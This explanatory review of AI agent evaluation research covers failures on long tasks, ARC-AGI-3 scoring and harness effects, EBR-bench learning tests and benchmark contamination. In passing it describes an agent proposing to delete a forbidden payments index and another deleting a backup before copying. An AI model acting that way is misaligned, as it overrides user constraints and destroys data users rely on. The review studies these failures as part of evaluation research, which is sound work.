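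Repeated runs of the same task can help separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the hazard rate during a task. In the example, two runs of the same 289-minute task would both succeed 50% of the time. If all tasks of that length were equally hard, both runs would succeed only 25% of the time. Zhao used such comparisons on METR's public data and found no clear sign that any model's hazard rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models tested on METR's original suite, the results suggested that it rises.

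This last finding is fragile. On the newer suite, it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code. Even if the result holds, it could just mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Zhao concludes that settling this requires experiments with the same task at several lengths.

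### Failing with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment on a task where every step is equally hard. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. The model only had to carry out these steps. It didn't need any knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it didn't need to plan because each word determined the next step.

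The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet by the 15th turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until the 69th turn. The models were therefore becoming less accurate on individual steps as the task went on.

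Accuracy could have fallen because the model had to take in more and more text, or because that text contained its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's previous answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so the amount of text mattered. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, self-conditioning.

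Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely text, and they never referred back to the earlier answers in their written reasoning. Removing the old answers from the record also helped models that didn't reason. So self-conditioning is a weakness of some models in some harnesses, and it needn't affect current agents, nearly all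 of which reason before they act.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tried managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's to about one in 540. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

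The experiment shows that a model can fail to carry out a plan even when the plan is perfect and each step is easy. It doesn't show that this is the main reason agents fail at real tasks, where they have many possible actions and have to make the plan themselves. Adding up numbers is also unusually sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong sum makes every later total wrong unless the model goes back and corrects it. The scoring gave no credit for such corrections.

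### Length without extra steps

If long tasks are hard because they have more steps, then tasks that are long in some other way should be easier than other tasks of the same length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found this for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, the model's success rate would drop below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 seconds to a minute.

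Long videos may just contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR tested whether success falls as the relevant footage gets longer. It ran GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video one needs to see to answer the question. For each doubling of the relevant footage, the success rate fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no fall. METR suspects that the number of steps needed for an answer stays about the same however long the video is.

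The length of a video differs from the length of the task, because a person can skip around and answer a question about an hour of footage in much less than an hour. METR had no data on how long people took to answer these questions, and it acknowledges that those times might have predicted difficulty better than video length.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, estimated human time predicted difficulty well, and better than it did on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the hard problems there are harder in ways other than length. So a strong relationship between length and failure doesn't prove that length causes failure, because the tasks that take people longest may also need the most difficult ideas.

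Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to vary the number of necessary steps directly. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions an agent takes.

The researchers then lengthened tasks in two ways. In operating-system and database tasks, they added steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as permission checks or filters. In web tasks and tasks for a simulated robot, they combined several jobs into one. Each level kept the tasks of the level below and added longer ones, so the type of task and the scoring stayed the same. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted all levels three times.

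Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. On web tasks it collapsed after very few extensions, and on robot tasks it fell steeply almost from the start, while on operating-system and database tasks it held up for longer. Simple compounding predicts a different shape, because pⁿ falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. One explanation is that the risk per step rises as tasks get longer. Another is that the extended tasks are also more complicated, since Wang and colleagues lengthened them by adding subgoals that an agent has to plan how to combine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that an agent's limit in one domain doesn't reliably predict its limit in another, even when task length is measured in necessary steps instead of human time.

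### Partial credit and running out of time

Most tests of long tasks record only whether the agent succeeded, not how far it got. Suppose a task has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task in only 35% of attempts, even though it does nine tenths of the work correctly on average.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents partial credit on 46 tasks, which include reproducing research results, repairing software and checking scientific data, all through typed commands. A program scores each part of a task and combines the results into a mark between 0 and 1. A mark of at least 0.95 counts as a pass. Agents have 90 minutes per task.

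Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models tested, passing 28.3% of the tasks with an average mark of 0.51. Across all models, 6.4% of runs passed, 30.8% achieved almost nothing, and the remaining 62.8% fell in between. Runs that narrowly missed a pass, with marks from 0.75 to 0.95, were nearly twice as common as passes. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but came close on five.

Agents most often failed because they were still working when the 90 minutes ran out, which happened in 79% of the 660 unresolved runs whose endings the paper classifies. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average marks between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can often carry out many correct actions in sequence but can't turn them into a finished product in time.

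A hazard rate is a poor description of runs that stop at a time limit, because they don't end in a fatal error. An agent may run out of time because it is undoing earlier mistakes or repeating checks, so that errors it could have repaired become failures at the deadline. Or it may just be slow, and would have finished with another hour. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these cases. Its scores are also low partly by design, because the researchers adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro within the same 90 minutes.

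### What long tasks test

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort failed runs by cause. The model agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two human experts agreed with each other somewhat less (0.61), so the categories leave room for interpretation. Three of the seven categories are mostly specific to long tasks: losing information, ignoring instructions and building on earlier mistakes.

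An agent on a long task has to keep track of its situation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent scrolls through a list of a project's contributors to compare their activity. By the time it reaches the end, the first entries no longer fit in its context, the text the model can take in. Better notes or a longer context would help here. But the situation can also change without the agent's involvement. If another program renames the folders the agent is working in, the agent needs to look again instead of relying on its notes.

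An agent also has to keep following its instructions throughout a long task. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the part of a database that handles payments, and much later, while cleaning up, the agent proposes deleting an index there. The instruction is still in the model's context, but it no longer influences what the model does. More memory wouldn't solve this, but a harness that repeats the important constraints from time to time might.

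Wang and colleagues argue that failures of planning and memory become dominant as tasks get longer. Their main chart divides failures by domain, not by length, so it supports the claim that these failures are common better than the claim that their share grows with length. Sinha and colleagues warn against mistaking slips in execution for poor reasoning. The two papers are compatible, since an agent that has to make its own plan can get either the plan or the execution wrong.

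Errors can be hard to notice because many produce no error message. An agent may prepare a table and forget to leave out deleted records, and every later count based on the table will be too high. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves without outside feedback, such as a test they can run. Telling models to verify their answers also didn't fully remove self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The earlier calculation, in which an agent fixes nine mistakes out of ten, is therefore most realistic for work like programming, where many mistakes make a test fail.

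An agent that notices a mistake still has to recover from it. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which would repeat an action that had already failed. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately. They gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, in which the agent repeatedly tries to improve a working program or model. Because a verifier scored each version, the researchers could see when a change had made the work worse and what the agent did next.

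GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same final scores, 0.66 and 0.65. GPT-5.5 was better at making changes that worked (0.96 against 0.89), while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks (0.92 against 0.86). So avoiding mistakes and recovering from them are partly separate abilities. Recovery was relatively easy in these tasks because the agents had to save their work after every round and could go back to an earlier version. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data, which leaves it no earlier version to restore.

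Finally, an agent has to stop at the right time. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, agents ended 124 runs before the time was up without having passed. Some gave up early, and Kimi K2.6 had an average mark of 0.11 when it quit. In 14 runs, the agent stopped with a mark of at least 0.75, apparently because it had judged the task finished. Seven models did this on the same task, with marks between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The benchmark's visible checks cover little more than file formats and a few simple examples, while most of the credit depends on hidden, harder cases. An agent that stops when the visible checks pass will therefore often stop too soon. To do better, it would have to spend its remaining time looking for faults that the visible checks don't detect.

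## How performance on novel tasks is measured

Researchers use novel tasks to test whether an agent can work out a method that its training did not supply. Long tasks differ in that an agent can fail one even though it knows how to do every part of it. The best-known tests of novel tasks are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of Chollet's essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

### Skill and skill-acquisition efficiency

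Chollet argued that with enough training data or hand-written rules, developers can make a system excel at almost any single task, so its score on that task doesn't show whether it could cope with a different one. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

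Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This depends on three things besides the skill a system reaches. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system has before it starts to learn the task. Experience is the information it then receives about the task, counting only what is relevant and new, so a thousand copies of one example count once. Generalisation difficulty is how much the solution has to differ from the simplest one that would have worked in practice. Leaving out the weights and averages in the essay's full formula, a system's efficiency on one task is

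efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill on the same test, but the second needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, the second is a tenth as efficient. If the simplest program that handles all the practice cases also handles the test, generalisation difficulty is zero, so the system's efficiency is zero even if its score is perfect.

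Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because the essay defines them using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method exists for finding that program. The ARC Prize Foundation instead tries to control them through the design of its tasks. To keep prior knowledge low, it uses only ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and symmetries, and some things act with a purpose. It leaves out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". It limits experience by giving only a few examples or, in the newest benchmark, by counting moves. It also makes the tasks differ from each other, so that solving one helps little with the next.

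These controls apply only during the test. Chollet's definition also puts a model's earlier training on similar puzzles in the denominator, but no ARC score accounts for it.

### How two puzzle formats became familiar

ARC-AGI-1 was hard for AI systems for about five years, although people found it easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the benchmark's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved only about 20% of the private puzzles, by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entries reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a model on the examples in a puzzle before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) then reported a further jump by o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering.

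The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same grid format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes for each instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize reported that late that year, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of the puzzles at $2.20 each, and a system that Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at $30 each. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. By then, ten of the listed models had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

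Some of this progress came from better reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite being trained on far more data than their predecessors. But the format had also become familiar to models, as Gemini's use of the benchmark's colour code showed. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation published about ten puzzles for every one it kept private. If the two sets are similar, training on imitations of the public puzzles leaves a model little to work out during the test. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from each cause without knowing what the models were trained on.

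### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the Foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, which it calls environments. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far. The games have four-character codes for names, so that the names reveal nothing about how to play.

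The Foundation designed the games to test four abilities. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try the controls to see what they do (exploration), work out how the patrols move (modelling) and decide what to aim for, since the game never states a goal (goal-setting). The player must then find a route and change it when a guard turns up in an unexpected place (planning and execution). A failure at any of the four can prevent progress, so a low score alone doesn't show which ability the player lacks.

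To check that the games differ enough, the designers looked for a single program that solves two games and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If such a program exists, the two games probably share too much.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of the games on 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the AI agents. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

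The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves them all. On the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Everyone who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished bp35. The private games are harder.

Only the 25 public games are available to developers. Another 55 are semi-private. The Foundation uses them to test commercial models through their developers' servers, so there is a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for its competition. It deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, with little overlap in their rules, because similarity between the sets had weakened the earlier benchmarks.

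### The action-efficiency score

The Foundation scores agents by how few actions they need to complete each level, compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, while reasoning, notes and calls to other tools are free. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the paper gives the agent's score for that level as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. If people need 20 actions for a level and the agent needs 50, the ratio is 0.4 and its square is 0.16, so the agent scores 16%. The Foundation squares the ratio to distinguish agents near the human level more clearly from those that waste many moves.

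The human baseline h and the cap changed in April 2026. Originally, h was the action count of the second-best player on the level, and no level could earn more than 100%. In at least one level, however, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so this baseline partly rewarded luck. A player who easily beat the baseline on every level except one also finished below 100%. The Foundation therefore set h to the median count among people who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. (As printed, the paper's formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%. The paper's text and the Foundation's announcement both give the maximum as 115%.)

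Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, for a total of 15. If the agent in the example matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes 50 actions instead of 20 on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.16) / 15 = 44%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%. This prevents an agent from making up for unfinished hard levels by being very fast on easy ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

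To limit costs, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people need for a level, which is 100 actions in the example. An agent that finished just in time would earn only 4% for the level, so the limit makes little difference to the score.

### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI at the launch on 25 March. Under the April scoring, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model available at launch, scored 0.50%. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games, with dates from ARC Prize's list.

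| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, harness adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
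| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The list gives one score per model, and Astra's comes from the adapted harness. The later scores near 100% probably come from adapted harnesses too, so they are better compared with Astra's 99.9% than with its 62.7%.

The Decoder, a news site, reported in July that Opus 5 had solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with the adapted harness needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games.

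Progress on ARC-AGI-3 didn't extend to every model that did well on the older puzzles. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games may require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and keeping track of a long series of moves. Thinking Machines may also have trained the model on many more puzzles than games.

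### The harness gap

The two Astra scores in the table come from the same model playing the same games in different harnesses. The standard harness shows the model the game and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness, which the Foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, replacing older material with a summary when the record becomes too long.

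OpenAI had already argued in July that these features matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

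OpenAI's 38.3% is not comparable to Opus 5's 30.2%, though some headlines compare them, because it comes from the easier public games, where Sol did better even with the official harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

Astra's results, from the Foundation's own tests, show a much larger gap.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
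|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI concludes that a test should use the settings its customers use, because a harness that discards reasoning makes a model look less capable than it is. The Foundation now reports results from both harnesses. The standard one compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and the Foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. According to The Decoder, Chollet conceded that different settings for different developers could make comparisons less fair, but he found this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

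*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a critical article in TNW, points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the adapted harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. It also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

That comparison was misleading, but TNW's title goes too far. With the same two features, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so much of Astra's 99.9% on harder games must come from the model. The best score with the standard harness also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The table suggests that Astra could nearly always work out the rules, but often lost what it had learned when the harness kept only its notes. The standard score therefore measures both learning and note-taking, which makes it a poor estimate of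 how well Astra learns. It is still useful for anyone who has to run a model without its developer's memory features.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games themselves, in which case the people who wrote it have done some of the learning. In one test by the Foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of a public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while studying three other public games. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% on the public games from July, and the Foundation published a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. For this reason, the Foundation keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. Preserving a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, so Astra's gap isn't evidence of this kind of help.

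### A board game played ten times

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent does the first time it meets a game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench to test whether agents improve with practice. Agents repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose it because it is too obscure for models to have memorised and needs little spatial reasoning. Unlike the ARC games, it comes with a rulebook. The part that Epoch uses has 21 objectives, and an experienced player takes two to four hours to play through it once.

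Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported almost no learning in the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could take notes and had up to 30 playthroughs, but their scores stayed roughly flat. An expert had achieved 20 objectives, far more than any of the models.

One weakness was easy to see. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round and random play lost 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, and they didn't get better at avoiding it. The agents also tried few different decks, even though a strong deck can double the maximum score. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. So they had trouble discovering good strategies, but they also had trouble following one.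 (A later, more specific guide helped more.)

Epoch now gives agents eight practice playthroughs followed by two scored ones, and takes the better of the two scores. To measure how much the practice helped, it compares this score with the score from runs that have only the two scored playthroughs. In July, the differences were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. This comparison comes closer to Chollet's idea than a final score does, because it relates a gain in skill to a known amount of experience.

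Epoch also had people play under similar conditions, and 13 stayed to the end. Since the release of Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have sometimes matched the best person. But Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch banned the card because it lets players avoid most of the planning that the benchmark is meant to measure. The best human player had used the same trick, and finding it is arguably a good example of learning. These perfect scores show that Astra found a strong strategy in an unfamiliar game, but they are weak evidence that it had mastered the rest of the game.

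Memory settings also affect scores on this benchmark. When Epoch made agents summarise their records sooner, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, objected that the setup for notes and summaries keeps agents from showing all they can learn. Epoch largely agrees, but wants to know how well models organise their own notes without help. The learning gains are therefore better read as a lower bound on what the models could do with better support.

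### Games, exploration and training

The most common objection to all these tests is that performance in games is weak evidence of performance at work. The Foundation partly agrees, writing that ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and clear goals, doesn't represent the complexity of the real world, and wouldn't prove general intelligence even with a score of 100%. Epoch argues that figuring something out from scratch is similar in a game and in a new job. The Foundation also cites its record, noting that ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and that those models then made coding agents useful.

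This record is only limited evidence that the scores predict success at unfamiliar work, because the jump on ARC-AGI-1 preceded success at coding, which has plenty of training data and exact checks. Low scores also predicted little about other games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but it could finish *Pokémon FireRed* and beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended. Those games are more familiar to a model than the Foundation's, since one is old and popular and the other is a sequel, and Sol played them with better harnesses. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 7.8% that Sol could hardly cope with new games.

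Other critics could object that the score penalizes harmless exploration. In much real work, checking a file again takes almost no time, and a careful agent should do it. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that tests everything twice and takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. Long reasoning doesn't lower the score, however, though it can be expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

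The Foundation replies that without a penalty, an agent could try moves blindly until something worked. The human baseline also includes the moves people spent exploring, so only exploration beyond what people needed lowers the score. That is a good reason to count actions, but it doesn't settle how heavily to penalise them. Models aren't told how the Foundation scores them, so they have no reason to save moves. A middling score is also ambiguous, because an agent could get 30% by completing under a third of the games as efficiently as people and failing the rest, or by completing every game with 1.8 times as many actions as people. The second agent is more useful for most practical purposes, so it helps to know the share of levels completed as well. This matters less near 100%, because an agent can only score that high by completing nearly everything in few moves.

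The objection about training is harder to answer. Developers can't see the private games, but they can train models on imitations of the 25 public ones, just as they could with the puzzles. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it on its official leaderboard. It can refuse to use a harness built for the games, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The best score rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in under six months, and the Foundation can't tell from its measurements how much of that increase came from practice on similar games. If much of it did, Astra's few actions per level would be weak evidence of its skill-acquisition efficiency, because most of the relevant experience would have come before the test.

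EBR-bench provides some evidence that narrow training isn't the whole explanation. Astra did much better than earlier models on both benchmarks, and training on grid games alone would be unlikely to produce both results, because a card game with a long rulebook has little in common with coloured grids that come without instructions. The evidence is weaker because so much of Astra's success at the card game came from one card, and because no one outside OpenAI can check whether the company trained it on a wide range of games.

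## Tests that separate length from novelty

METR's tasks and the ARC Prize Foundation's games differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell from a model's scores on the two how much of its difficulty comes from length and how much from novelty. To separate these effects, they need tasks that vary in length but not novelty, or in novelty but not length. Such tasks are hard to make because long tasks tend to contain more that is new, and because the usual measure of length, the time humans take, depends on how familiar the work is.

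### How length and novelty get mixed up

Suppose that each hour of a software project has a 10% chance of presenting a problem unlike anything in an agent's training, and that the agent always fails at such problems but never at familiar work. It will complete 90% of one-hour tasks but only 43% of eight-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon will be about six and a half hours. Novelty causes every one of these failures, but someone who saw only the time horizon might conclude that the agent loses track of long tasks.

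METR's suite shows signs of this link. When Kwa and colleagues scored its tasks for messiness, the messier tasks tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had high scores. Novelty is one factor in the messiness score, and another is the need to gather information the agent couldn't have known beforehand. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points below what the task's length predicted. The suite has no very messy tasks of any length. The highest score was 8 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

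Human time is also complicated to use as a measure because a newcomer and an expert can take very different times to do the same job. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix four issues in METR's own code. The table lists these issues, along with the average score of OpenAI's o1. Maintainers graded each fix from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to use).

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Average score of o1 |
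|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.88 |
| Another small fix | 5 min | 69 min | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0 |
| Change how a statistical resampling weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 0 |

The contractor's solution to the last issue scored only 0.25, so a usable one would have taken even longer. (The contractor on the second issue worked on a slightly different version of it.)

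Three of these jobs took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor more than an hour. Most of the extra time presumably went into learning how the code was organised and what its tools did. Some contractors had to look up DVC, a program for tracking versions of data, or remind themselves what bootstrapping meant. The models already had this knowledge but handled the wider context of a real codebase poorly. So a task can take a newcomer a long time because it requires knowledge that a model already has. Conversely, writing the comments was quick for anyone who knew the code, but the three models METR tried never completed the job in about 30 attempts.

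Being new to a codebase seems to matter most on short tasks. The human time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, tried four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two problems rated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, as predicted. Seven attempts on six problems aren't much evidence, but the pattern makes sense if getting to know the code takes about an hour whatever the size of the fix.

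Familiarity may help explain why time horizons grew faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's suite. Claude 3 Opus had a 50% time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's suite and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. Evaluators could measure the effect of familiarity by timing both a newcomer and an expert on every task. If the two take about equally long, the task depends little on background knowledge. If the newcomer takes 16 times as long, most of the newcomer's time goes to learning what the expert already knows.

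### Checking whether a task is new to a model

Timing people can show how much they gain from already knowing the work. Outsiders can't look up what a model was trained on, so they have to rely on indirect checks.

SWE-bench Verified shows what happens when familiarity goes unnoticed. Its problems come from the public histories of open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib, so the problems and their accepted fixes are on the internet. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and developers widely used it to report progress in programming. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that they stop using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

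OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI named training on the benchmark's problems and solutions as a second major fault.

The two faults can reinforce each other. Suppose a test accepts only a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem without having seen the original fix will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that has memorized the fix will use the right name and pass. The problems that look hardest may therefore partly measure memorization.

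OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for faults too. The rise alone can't show how much the models' general programming ability improved.

Keeping the test tasks private stops models from memorising them but doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones, as seems to have happened with the ARC puzzles. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that private tasks from the same collection as the training tasks share its tools, templates and scoring rules. A model can learn to exploit these regularities and improve on the private tasks without becoming more capable elsewhere.

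Another check is to use tasks written after the model's training data ends. METR's code issues were recent and internal, so METR could be confident the models had not seen them. But a new task can still be routine. A missing-file error that first occurred yesterday is much like thousands of older ones, and a programmer or a model can fix it the same way. The check also may not work for the next model, because its training data may include the task.

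Researchers can also alter a known task in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether the agent still succeeds. A sharp drop in its success rate suggests that the agent relied on memory of the original. But the changes may also make the task easier or harder. Kwa and colleagues modified a task in which the agent searches a set of folders for a fact in a report. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and no longer said which report to look in. The time humans needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%.

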